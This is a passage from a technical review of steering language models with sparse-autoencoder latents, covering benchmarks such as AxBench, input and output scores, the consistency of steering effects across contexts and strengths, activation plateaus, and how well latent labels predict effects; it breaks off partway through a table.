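Steering along a latent that fires on discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. Anthropic pointed out that a latent's label describes the topic of the texts it fires on, which doesn't determine whether the latent will make the model more or less biased. The researchers concluded that there is no inherent reason for a latent's effects to match the contexts that activate it.

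Some of the side effects may come from the model's own associations. Views on abortion and immigration go together in much political writing, and in preliminary experiments, prompts had on-target and off-target effects comparable to those of steering. The experiments steered the user's question as well as the model's answer, which could have changed how the model understood the question. They tested only 29 latents, chosen for their topics from a dictionary of millions, so they can't show how common such side effects are.

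### Intervention success and coherence

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, compared SAE latents with other ways of steering four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3-8B. They chose ten easy topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco, and wrote 210 open-ended prompts, such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished".

The intervention success rate measures how often the model's text mentions the topic after the edit. Llama-3.1-8B rates the text's coherence, which covers grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. Each method has its own unit of strength, so the methods are compared by how far each edit moved the model's activity, relative to the size of that activity. A method has a poor trade-off between success and coherence if it succeeds only with edits large enough to ruin the text.

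Steering with the logit lens generally succeeded more often than steering with latents. The logit lens method raises a token's score and maps the change back into the residual stream through an approximate inverse of the output matrix. Success varied between topics and models for all the methods, and successful steering often made the text less coherent. None of the methods worked as well as prompting the model to mention the topic.

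Bhalla and colleagues think wrong labels probably explain much of the SAEs' poor results. The test also put SAEs at a disadvantage. All ten topics are particular words or names, which suits a method in which each direction stands for a token, and Bhalla and colleagues left out the reconstruction error when they steered with latents.

### AxBench

The best-known comparison is AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues. Its main dataset has 500 concepts for each of two layers of a Gemma-2 model. Every concept comes from the automatic label of one latent, so each concept has a latent that supposedly represents it. For each concept, the model answers ten ordinary instructions while a method steers it towards the concept. The benchmark uses five of the answers to choose the steering strength and the other five to score the method.

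A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (r) and for fluency (f). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

An answer with a zero on any of the three ratings gets zero overall, so a method can't make up for broken text by mentioning the concept more often. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5.

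Arad and colleagues set AxBench's published scores for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B beside results of their own:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (trained edit to the activity) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 (direction learned from labelled texts) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA (small set of trained weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
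| Latent with the concept's label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latent chosen by activations on labelled texts | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

In the published scores, latents scored lower than every other method, including the difference in means, which is the average activity on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Prompting scored far higher than the rest, but it has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions, and its score is weak evidence of whether latents have the effects their labels predict. The latents' low score of 0.191 is more relevant to that question, because the concepts came from the latents' own labels and steering with those latents still rarely produced fluent, relevant text about the concept.

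Wrong labels can't be the whole explanation, because the scores hardly changed when Wu and colleagues picked the latent whose activations best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. Apparently, a latent can track a concept well and still be a poor way to make the model write about it.

### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues replied that AxBench had used the wrong latents. Some latents mainly respond to what is in the text, and others mainly affect what the model outputs next, so Arad and colleagues defined a score for each role. Both scores start from L, the 20 tokens that the latent promotes most according to the logit lens.

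For the input score, they take up to 100 sentences on which the latent fires strongly and collect the token where it peaks in each. If T is that set of tokens,

S_in = (number of tokens in T that are also in L) / (number of tokens in T)

The output score requires an intervention. The model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", while the latent's activation goes up by ten times the largest activation at that position. They then find the token from L that the model ranks highest and calculate

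P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

S_out = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the first factor is almost 1 for any token near the top of the ranking. In practice, the output score is close to the probability that steering gives to the latent's best token.

They calculated both scores for 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third it was the other way round, and in between both were low. Few latents scored high on both.

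The profile partly reflects the logit lens. An early Gemma latent that detects a token often seems to also promote it, which raises its input score. This doesn't happen in Llama's early layers, so their profile might be quite different. Late latents have few layers between them and the output, so a strong push towards the tokens in L will usually raise those tokens' probabilities.

A latent with a low output score can still affect the model's output. One latent at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires on "primary", and the logit lens lists variants of that word. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is near zero. With strong steering, the model writes "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". This effect is sensible, but it comes through a word that isn't in L, as the "Manhattan" latent discussed earlier might do. By contrast, a latent at layer 22 with an output score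 of 0.81 promotes "hair", and at a moderate strength the model writes a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

Even the few latents with two high scores tend to promote what follows a word. For example, a latent with "contact" at the top of its list makes the model write about lenses. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser connection in a latent that fires on "tourism" and promotes destination names such as Malibu and Kauai.

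### How much the filter gains

Arad and colleagues first tested the output score on the random latents by counting how many tokens from L appeared in short steered texts. Dropping latents with an output score below 0.01 removed about 60% of them and raised the average count from 0.5–0.6 by around 0.4. Keeping only latents with a score of at least 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4, while dropping latents at random made no difference. This test is somewhat circular, because the count and the output score both measure how strongly steering promotes the tokens in L.

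The AxBench test is more independent, because the judge checks for the labelled concept without being given L. At layer 20, the strict filter raised Arad and colleagues' score from 0.293 to 0.546, a factor of 1.9. The filtered score is nearly three times AxBench's published 0.191, but part of that gain came from other differences between the two studies. At layer 31, the filter raised the score only from 0.387 to 0.470, a factor of 1.2, and the other differences accounted for three-quarters of the gain over the published score.

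They suggest that a different sample of instructions and an unstable judge may explain the higher unfiltered scores. The order of averaging could be another reason. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each text and then averages over texts. Arad and colleagues first averaged each rating over a concept's five test texts and then took the harmonic mean, which can never give a lower result. Suppose one text contains the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and a second follows the instruction but lacks the concept, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2. Each text has a harmonic mean of 0, so AxBench's method gives 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 1.2, higher than prompting's score in the table.

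The strict filter also changes which concepts are scored. The paper doesn't report how many of the 500 passed at each layer. Layer 20 is slightly less than halfway through the model, where output scores are mostly near zero, so the number may well be small. A small final group might also explain why the scores changed unevenly as the filter tightened, from 0.325 to 0.373, then 0.338, then 0.546. The concepts that passed could be easier for every method, but the scores for LoRA, ReFT-r1 and prompting are averages over all 500. The filter also doesn't help anyone who wants to steer towards a rejected concept.

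At layer 20, the filtered latents of Arad and colleagues scored 0.546 for steering, which is 91% of LoRA's score, 87% of ReFT-r1's and 70% of LoReFT's. In the abstract of the published version, they describe filtered steering as matching supervised methods, which is too strong for this layer. At layer 31, the filtered latents beat ReFT-r1 but scored lower than LoRA and LoReFT.

### The comparisons of 2026

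Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels instead of filtering by effect. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with topics such as "baseball", and predicted a post's tags from the share of its tokens on which each latent fired. They dropped rare tags, as well as latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches between latent and tag in each forum. They then steered the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B on a task like AxBench's, choosing a strength for each latent.

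In several forums, the latents scored about as high as AxBench's figure for LoRA, though prompting still did better. On the concept rating alone, the latents came close to prompting. The result held at layer 17, which Jørgensen and Hansen had not used to develop the method. They were surprised that the output score helped little, since without it they were choosing latents only by their activations.

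This seems to conflict with AxBench, where choosing latents by activations didn't help. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, while AxBench requires a latent for every concept. They also counted a latent as detecting a tag only if it fired on at least 5% of a post's tokens. Such latents probably represent the topic of a whole text, which is more useful for writing the next sentence than the fact that the last word was "primary".

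The match with LoRA is less certain, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench instead of running LoRA on their own tags. Prompting scored higher on those tags than on AxBench's labels, which suggests that the tags are easier concepts, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. The judge may also be unreliable, because it sometimes gave a concept rating of 0 to texts that were clearly about the topic.

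Liu and colleagues tested the output-score filter on the 500 concepts for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. Without a filter, the latents scored 0.140. Their own filter uses a language model to judge whether a latent will steer well, based on descriptions of both the latent's inputs and its measured effects. Averaged over different numbers of retained concepts, this filter improved on the unfiltered score by 23% and on the output-score filter by 30.5%. The output-score filter therefore did about 6% worse than no filter.

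Both filters used the same generated texts and the same judge, so the comparison is fair. It doesn't refute Arad and colleagues, who used a larger model, another judge, other instructions and another rule for choosing the strength. Arad's rule alone lowered the unfiltered score from 0.140 to 0.105 when Liu and colleagues applied it to their own texts. Even the better of Liu's two filters averages only about 0.17.

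Steering with several latents at once still requires choosing them well. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compares several ways of ranking latents and finds that steering didn't improve steadily with any of them as more top-ranked latents were added. The paper infers that some highly ranked latents have little effect or work against the target.

Prompting still does best in the comparisons that include it. Jørgensen and Hansen accept this and describe steering as a form of "controlled damage", more useful for checking labels than in production. It is still unclear whether well-chosen latents can match methods trained on labelled examples. Arad et al. and Jørgensen and Hansen both report scores close to LoRA's, but neither group tested LoRA on the concepts it had kept for its latents.

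## Whether a latent's effect is stable across contexts and strengths

Steering studies usually average a latent's effect over prompts and report it at the strength that worked best, which can hide a lot of variation. If adding a latent raises the logit of "France" on half the prompts and lowers it by the same amount on the other half, its average effect is zero. To explain or control a model with a latent, researchers need to know whether an effect seen on one prompt at one strength will recur at other strengths and on other prompts.

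### How a fixed edit becomes a varying one

Removing latent i changes the residual stream by −fᵢ(x) dᵢ. The size of this edit varies between contexts, but its direction is always the same. The later layers that process it can still respond differently each time. Suppose a latent adds 1 to a coordinate u, and two later neurons read that coordinate:

n₁ = ReLU(u + a − 1),  n₂ = ReLU(u + b − 1)

The first neuron raises the logit of "apple" and the second raises that of "car". Let a be 1 if "apple" appeared earlier in the prompt and 0 otherwise, and let b do the same for "car". If the prompt contains "apple" but not "car", removing the latent lowers n₁ from 1 to 0 and leaves n₂ at 0, so only the logit of "apple" falls. If it contains "car" but not "apple", only the logit of "car" falls. The two logit changes are perpendicular, even though the latent's role in both prompts is roughly to repeat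 the earlier word.

Attention can cause the same kind of variation, because what a head copies depends on the earlier tokens. The rescaling step can too, because it depends on the size of the whole residual stream.

### Measuring agreement between effects

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measure this variation with a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis:

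1. Collect up to 64 contexts in which the latent fires.
2. In each context, run the model on the dictionary's full reconstruction and on the reconstruction without the latent, and record the change in all the logits.
3. Scale each of the n logit changes to length one, giving v₁, …, vₙ.
4. Average the cosine over all pairs of contexts:

C = (1 / n(n − 1)) Σ_{i≠k} vᵢ · vₖ

C is 1 if the effects all point the same way, and the researchers count a latent as having one shared direction if C is at least 0.80. A low C can have several causes. For example, if two effects point along u and two along −u, C is −1/3, although all four lie on one line. The researchers therefore also check for effects that point in opposite directions along one axis, for several clusters of directions, and for effects confined to a few dimensions.

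The 0.80 threshold is strict because the cosine covers Gemma's whole vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. Suppose removing a latent always lowers the logit of "France" by 1 and also shifts other logits by a vector of length 2 that is unrelated from one context to the next. The cosine between the effects in two contexts is then 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so the latent falls below the threshold even though its effect on "France" is the same in both.

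### Latents for facts and latents for operations

Hoang and colleagues borrow terms from programming to distinguish value-like latents from pointer-like ones. A value-like latent carries the same information wherever it fires, as a latent for Paris would. A pointer-like latent supports an operation, such as copying, on content that comes from the prompt. The latent in the apple-and-car example is pointer-like, and one would expect the effects of such latents to vary.

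They looked for both kinds in three dictionaries of about 65,000 latents each, all trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The value-like group consists of latents that a learned mask selected for changing a city's country in RAVEL. For the pointer-like group, they used four tasks whose instructions or examples are in the prompt, and took the latents that fired at the last token on at least 90% of a task's examples. This gave between 4 and 78 latents for each combination of task and dictionary. (They treat translation as a mixed case, because the answer also depends on vocabulary learned in training.)

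To test whether the model uses the pointer-like latents, the researchers ablated each set together at the last token, using only examples the model had answered correctly. They compared the result with 20 control sets of the same size, whose latents had similar firing rates and average activations. These are the results for the TopK dictionary:

| Task | Latents ablated | Accuracy afterwards | Average accuracy with control sets |
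|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed an earlier sequence | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Apply labels defined in the prompt | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Complete rules about made-up words | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translate a word | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

The Matryoshka dictionary gave similar results. The effects were weaker with the ReLU dictionary, where ablating the copying latents lowered accuracy only to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the controls. In all twelve combinations, ablating the selected set hurt performance more than ablating the average control set. This is good evidence that the model relies on these sets, though some of the latents may represent the format of the prompt rather than the operation. The experiment also doesn't show which latents within a set matter.

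### How many latents have one stable effect

The next table adds up the results for the three dictionaries. A pointer-like latent selected for two tasks counts twice, and the value-like column leaves out 8,750 latents with too few measurable effects.

| Pattern of effects | Pointer-like | Value-like |
|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 3 (1.3%) | 25 (0.2%) |
| Both ends of an axis, or several clusters | 0 | 26 (0.2%) |
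| A few dimensions, or an average effect with variation in a few dimensions | 3 (1.3%) | 2,032 (19.1%) |
| Spread over many dimensions | 74 (31.0%) | 2,589 (24.4%) |
| No pattern met the criteria | 159 (66.5%) | 5,960 (56.1%) |

Almost no latent had the same effect on the logits in every context. Value-like latents were much more likely to have effects confined to a few dimensions, but no more likely to have effects along a single direction. The value-like group is loosely defined. In the ReLU dictionary, the mask selected 12,900 latents, about a fifth of the total, and 40% of them had measurable effects in fewer than eight contexts. Many of the others may have little to do with countries.

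Duan also found inconsistent steering effects in larger models. Duan added one unit of a latent's decoder direction at the last token and measured the absolute cosine between the logit change in each context and the latent's average change. In the groups of latents tested on new text, the average cosines were 0.80 to 0.88 for Pythia-70M, 0.54 to 0.61 for GPT-2, and about 0.2 for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The edit passed through one later layer in Pythia, four in GPT-2, 13 in Gemma and 15 in Llama. We would expect this pattern if later layers make the effects vary, but the models and dictionaries also differ in other ways.

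### One latent at several strengths

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, varied both the kind of edit and its strength. Each row of their grid is a kind of edit (one latent, several latents together or a random direction), and each column is a coefficient c that multiplies unit-length decoder directions. They argue that the usual check on a label covers only one cell of this grid.

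Their main example is a latent in the chat model Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it fires most strongly on text in which the model denies having thoughts or emotions. They steered with it on eight questions about the model's identity, taking 12 answers to each:

| Coefficient c | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

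If the label described the latent's effect, raising the latent should not make disclaimers rarer. At +500, the model instead wrote like a contemplative philosopher, with phrases such as "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". Most of this text was poor. Only 12 of the 96 answers had a varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word sequence, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A standard check for loops and very short outputs flagged none of the 96 steered answers.

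Steering a similar latent in Gemma-2-2B-it produced much better text. At c = −200, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, the share using a collective "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%, and 88.9% of answers passed the stricter quality check. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen consider this the cleaner demonstration that the label misses part of what the latent does. But if the label is right, a negative coefficient should reduce disclaimers, so only the rise in "we" is unexpected. The Qwen result does contradict the label, but mostly in degraded text.

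It's unclear how common such switches are. A rule for detecting them flagged one case in 50 Qwen latents, but the researchers rejected it after reading the outputs. The rule also missed the disclaimer latent.

### Suppressing three latents together

The same study tested three Qwen latents labelled as philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer and wonder at the cosmos. With any one of them suppressed at c = −500, the model could still do unrelated tasks, such as writing a recipe. When the researchers suppressed all three at the same strength, a recipe for tomato soup kept its layout but contained meaningless entries such as "Vc. 100+". They conclude that the model can work without any one of these latents but needs at least some of them to produce sensible content. This resembles the compensation described earlier for other components.

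The joint edit is also larger. The three decoder directions have pairwise cosines of −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11, so their sum has length

√(3 + 2(−0.02 + 0.24 + 0.11)) ≈ 1.91

Suppressing all three at −500 is therefore about as large an edit as suppressing one at −1000. To separate the effect of an edit's size from that of its direction, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared edits that distorted the residual stream by the same amount. In all three rows below, the steered activation had 1.5 to 1.6 times the norm of the original and a cosine similarity of 0.64 with it.

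| Edit to Qwen | c | Outputs with placeholder text |
|---|---|---|
| Three latents together | −500 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| Philosophy-of-mind latent alone | −1000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| 50 random directions, one at a time | −1000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |

The size of the edit can't explain the placeholders. But the detector looked for the kinds of code that appeared in the joint outputs, so it was more likely to find them there. Vocabulary diversity, a more general measure, differed only slightly between the edits. It fell to 56% of normal with the joint edit and to 65% with either of the others.

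The researchers also suppressed five other sets of three latents, each with a combined direction of nearly the same length as the original set's. None of the 360 outputs contained placeholders, but the share that failed the standard quality check ranged from 8% to 54% across these sets, compared with 4% for the original three. Suppressing other latents could therefore do as much damage or more, but of the sets tested, only the original three produced placeholders when suppressed.

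In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the size of the edit explains more of the joint effect. Suppressing three latents at c = −10 ruined 20.8% of outputs on unrelated tasks, while suppressing one at −10 ruined none. Scaling the single edit up to the size of the joint one ruined 12.5%, which is not clearly different from 20.8% with 24 outputs per condition. Random directions of that size ruined none of 120 outputs and left vocabulary diversity at 90% of normal, while both latent edits of that size cut it to about 30%. Latent directions were also far more damaging than random ones in Gemma, where the joint edit at +200 ruined 58.3% of outputs and random directions of the same size ruined 1.7%.

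### Activation plateaus

Small changes to a model's activations often have little effect on its predictions. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated GPT-2's activations at an early layer towards random directions. In their example, the predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They call this flat region an activation plateau, and they didn't find one when they started from randomly generated activations.

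*Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) studied where plateaus come from in GPT-2 Large. The experiment took two texts that differed only in the last token and gradually moved the model's activations from the first text's to the second's. For some pairs the output changed steadily, but for others it stayed near the first text's output and then jumped to the second's. Each later layer made the plateaus flatter and the jump sharper. Holding the MLP outputs fixed removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference.

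A latent can therefore appear inert under weak steering and still have a large effect under stronger steering. This is another reason not to extrapolate from a gradient, since the slope on a plateau is of little use for predicting the effect of steering beyond it.

Plateaus might also provide a way to test latents without using their labels. If a model computes with overlapping features, it needs some way to suppress the interference between them. It should then be more sensitive to edits along real feature directions than to edits along other directions. Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 was more sensitive to edits towards its activity on another real text than to random edits. They later lost confidence in this result because their edits also subtracted part of the original activity, and that subtraction has a large effect by itself.

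Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, designed a better baseline, the difference between two random vectors whose coordinates vary together as those of real activity do. At layer 6, the decoder directions of every dictionary they tried affected the output more than uniformly random directions did. Their effects were sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than those of the new baseline, depending on the type of dictionary and how sparse it was. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen drew their random directions uniformly, so some of the gap they found between latents and random directions may come from the weaker baseline.

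Another test uses synthetic activations built from latents. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that these have less pronounced plateaus around them than real activations do, so real activations have some structure that a simple sum of latents doesn't reproduce.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared latents with mixtures of latents. They rotated the activity at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B towards one decoder direction, towards another and towards mixtures of the two, and recorded how large each edit had to be before a late layer's response crossed a threshold. They then fitted the exponent p in

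(s₁/t₁)ᵖ + (s₂/t₂)ᵖ = 1

Here t₁ and t₂ are the edit sizes needed to cross the threshold along each direction alone, and s₁ and s₂ are the two components of the smallest mixed edit that crosses it. If p is 2, the model doesn't treat the two directions differently from their mixtures. If p is greater than 2, a mixed edit has to be larger than an edit along one direction. For two equally sensitive directions, an equal mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large.

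The average p was 2.28 for latents (95% confidence interval 2.14 to 2.47), 2.42 for differences in means between contrasting prompts, and 2.03 for random directions. By the formula, an equal mixture of two latents has to be about 4% larger than an edit along either one, compared with 6% for differences in means and 0.5% for random directions. The highest possible figure is 41%, so the model seems to respond only slightly differently to latents than to random directions. The latents were the 33 most active in a single dictionary, so they may not be typical.

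The true advantage of feature directions may be larger than measured. In a toy model with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 along the true feature directions, but only 2.3 to 2.6 along directions that had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with them. A high p doesn't prove that a direction is a feature, though. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for the directions with the highest p and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

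### Predicting side effects before steering

Measuring a latent's effects in many contexts takes a lot of computation, so it would help to predict which latents steer cleanly. Duan tested the single predictors described earlier and also combined measures of decoder geometry, firing patterns, which latents fire together and direct effects on the logits in one regression. The regression predicted how many later latents would be disturbed by steering a given latent. For latents left out of the fit, the rank correlation between the predicted and measured numbers was 0.56 in GPT-2, 0.61 in Pythia, 0.38 in Gemma and 0.63 in Llama.

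Duan then used such predictions to choose groups of 25 to 32 "clean" and "messy" latents and steered with them on new text. In this table, consistency is the cosine measure described above, and side effects are the number of later latents disturbed per unit of change in the logits.

| Model | Consistency, clean vs messy | Side effects, clean vs messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.61 vs 0.54 | 3.49 vs 4.01 |
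| Pythia-70M | 0.88 vs 0.80 | 0.68 vs 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 vs 0.21 (not significant) | 0.43 vs 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 vs 0.21 (not significant) | 0.21 vs 0.28 |

The chosen latents did better on both measures only in GPT-2. In Llama they had about a quarter fewer side effects, but their effects were no more consistent. This benefit may depend on the dictionary, since with a Llama dictionary four times as wide, screening improved consistency rather than reducing side effects.

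These results also come from a very small edit. Duan added one unit of the decoder direction, whereas Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a coefficient of −200 to change how Gemma wrote, although at a later layer. A latent that appears to have few side effects at one unit may still be on a plateau, where small edits barely change the output, so its side effects at a useful strength could be quite different.

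### What to report beyond one prompt and one strength

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen recommend sweeping the strength with a check on text quality, suppressing related latents together on both target and unrelated tasks, and including random directions matched for distortion. Together with the other findings, this suggests reporting the following for any latent someone intends to rely on:

- **Contexts:** how often the labelled token or behaviour moves in the predicted direction, along with the agreement between the full logit changes. The first tests the label, and the second shows how much else changes from one context to the next.
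- **Strengths:** results for positive and negative edits, with each strength given relative to both the latent's natural maximum and the size of the residual stream.
- **Text quality:** vocabulary diversity compared with unsteered answers to the same prompts, since checks for loops can miss repetitive text.
- **Controls:** other latents and random directions of the same total length, with the random directions drawn to match how real activity varies.

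Testing whether a latent's effect is stable across contexts and strengths requires a lot of generated text. Screening 50 Qwen latents for changes of voice took 12,000 outputs, or 240 per latent, and that didn't include joint edits or random directions. This is practical for a few latents that someone plans to use, but not for a dictionary of 65,000.

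## How well a latent's label predicts its effect

Anyone working with a whole dictionary has to rely mostly on its labels. Several groups have sampled many units, or compared many dictionaries, to test whether a label that fits the activations also predicts what an intervention does.

### Observational and interventional tests

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, a study that later work follows, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons from the best-labelled 0.6%, for which activations predicted from the label had a correlation of at least 0.8 with the real ones.

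The observational test treats a label as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the label covers and on nothing else. GPT-3.5 listed words that fitted each label and put them in sentences. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of these words, and the labels covered only 50% of the strings on which the neurons fired. A label can have such errors and still score a correlation of 0.8, because GPT-4 computed the correlation on only ten passages, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron labelled "the years 2000 and 2001" fires only on "2000", those ten passages will probably not include "2001", so the error goes unnoticed.

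The interventional test resembles RAVEL, described earlier. GPT-2 XL completes "The capital of Canada is" with some of its neurons' activations replaced by their values from the same sentence about another country. Huang and colleagues used twelve such tasks and chose neurons from each layer in three ways: by their labels, by how well their activations matched the relevant words in the test prompts, and at random.

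On most tasks, neurons chosen by label had about the same effect as random ones, though their effect was somewhat larger for numbers. Neurons chosen by activation had a much larger effect on every task, and in the first layer the top 20% by activation produced 80% of the layer's effect. Activations therefore contained information about effects that the labels left out, although choosing by activation had the advantage of using the test prompts. No single neuron changed the model's answer on any task. SAEs are meant to improve on neurons in this respect, so the result can't be applied to latents.

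### Recognising a label from steered text

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, designed an interventional test that can run on many latents automatically. They call it intervention scoring:

1. Collect 40 passages in which the latent fires, and cut each off at the first token where it does.
2. On ten of them, steer with the latent and show a language model which next tokens became more likely. The language model writes a label for the effect.
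3. On the other 30, let the model write up to eight tokens with steering and up to eight without.
4. Ask a second language model how probable the label is as a description of what each text contains an unusual amount of.

The score is the average gain in the label's log-probability:

S = E[log p(label | steered text)] − E[log p(label | unsteered text)]

If the judge gives "reputation" a probability of 0.02 after a steered text and 0.002 after an unsteered one, that pair contributes log 10, or about 2.3. Very strong steering can make any latent's effect easy to describe, because it forces the model to produce the same few tokens every time. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjust the strength for each latent so that steering shifts the next-token probabilities by a fixed amount.

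At layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B, latents scored higher than the units of a randomly initialised dictionary, and correct labels scored higher than shuffled ones. The method helps interpret latents whose inputs are hard to describe but whose effects are simple. One such latent makes the model write words about reputation. It fires wherever such words are likely to come next, which can happen in many kinds of text, and its activation-based label barely helped a judge recognise those texts (it scored 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5).

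Paulo and colleagues also found a slight negative correlation between intervention scores and a score for how well labels predict activations. Latents with easily described inputs had slightly less easily described effects, at least at that layer. The two scores graded different labels, one written from activations and the other from effects, so the correlation doesn't show that labels which fit the activations predict effects badly. Because the shift was fixed, the intervention scores also don't show how large a latent's effect is on ordinary text.

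### Labels written from effects

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared labels from different sources on the same two tests. They sampled 40 random latents per layer from each of several public dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2, for a total of 9,600. Besides the usual labels from top-activating texts, they had GPT-4o mini write one set of labels from logit-lens tokens and another from the tokens whose logits changed most when they clamped the latent on 32 random prompts.

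For the input test, another language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The label passes if the latent's average activation is higher on the first five. For the output test, a judge sees three sets of steered texts, one from the latent and two from other latents chosen at random, and must pick the set that matches the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The table gives the pass rates on the input test and then the output test for three groups of latents.

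| Source of the label | Llama-3.1-8B, MLP | GPT-2, residual stream | GPT-2, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating texts | 56% / 50% | 44% / 44% | 40% / 34% |
| Logit lens | 20% / 48% | 24% / 43% | 6% / 38% |
| Measured logit changes | 25% / 53% | 25% / 43% | 6% / 37% |
| All three together | 63% / 52% | 60% / 47% | 50% / 37% |

The output scores are low after correcting for guessing. If the judge recognises a share p of the latents and guesses on the rest, the pass rate is p + (1 − p)/3. For labels from top-activating texts, this gives a p of about 24%, 16% and 1% in the three groups. These figures may be too low, since the steering was mild, each text had at most 25 tokens, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the test fairly noisy.

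They conclude that output-centric labels describe effects better, but in these three groups the advantage was small, at most about four percentage points, and the ordinary labels were slightly ahead for GPT-2's residual stream. Combining the sources helped more consistently, especially on the input test. For example, one latent fires on text about business and competition and promotes words about war, so it seems to represent phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither label alone would suggest.

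They read 100 pairs of labels from Gemma's dictionaries, in which both labels had passed their tests, to see how often the two kinds disagree. The labels were similar in 41% of pairs and had no clear relation in 13%. In 23%, the two labels described different aspects of the latent that made sense together, as in the war example. In the remaining 23%, the logit-lens label was a more general version of the other label.

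Output-centric labels can also help activate latents that have no ordinary label because nobody has seen them fire. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such latents from Gemma's dictionaries and used the tokens each latent promotes to write up to 1,600 prompts for it. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream latents and 9% of the MLP ones. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start marker and one token, so the result shows that these latents can fire, but not that they do anything on natural text.

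### A comparison of 90 dictionaries

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2026, first released in October 2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whether dictionaries with better labels are also better for steering. They trained 90 dictionaries of about 16,000 latents each, using five designs and six levels of sparsity on one middle layer of each of three models: Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B.

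For each dictionary they averaged two scores over 100 latents. The interpretability score is the share of 14 passages for which a judge, given only the label, correctly says whether the latent fires. The steering score follows AxBench, with the label as the concept. They then compared the two rankings of the dictionaries with Kendall's τ, which, leaving ties aside, is

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

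Kendall's τ between the dictionaries' label scores and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419, so the dictionary with better labels was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Part of this agreement comes from sparsity, since sparser dictionaries tended to do better on both scores. Among dictionaries of similar sparsity, τ averaged only 0.165, and its interval included zero.

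Wang and colleagues also proposed a way to find latents that steer well without using their labels. The model reads "From my experience," with and without the latent amplified, and they record the probability p of its most likely next token. The change in confidence is

ΔC = −log p(steered) + log p(unsteered)

If amplifying a latent raises the top probability from 0.2 to 0.6, ΔC is −1.10. The latents with the largest changes in either direction are kept, since both kinds clearly affect what the model writes next.

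| Latents used for steering | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
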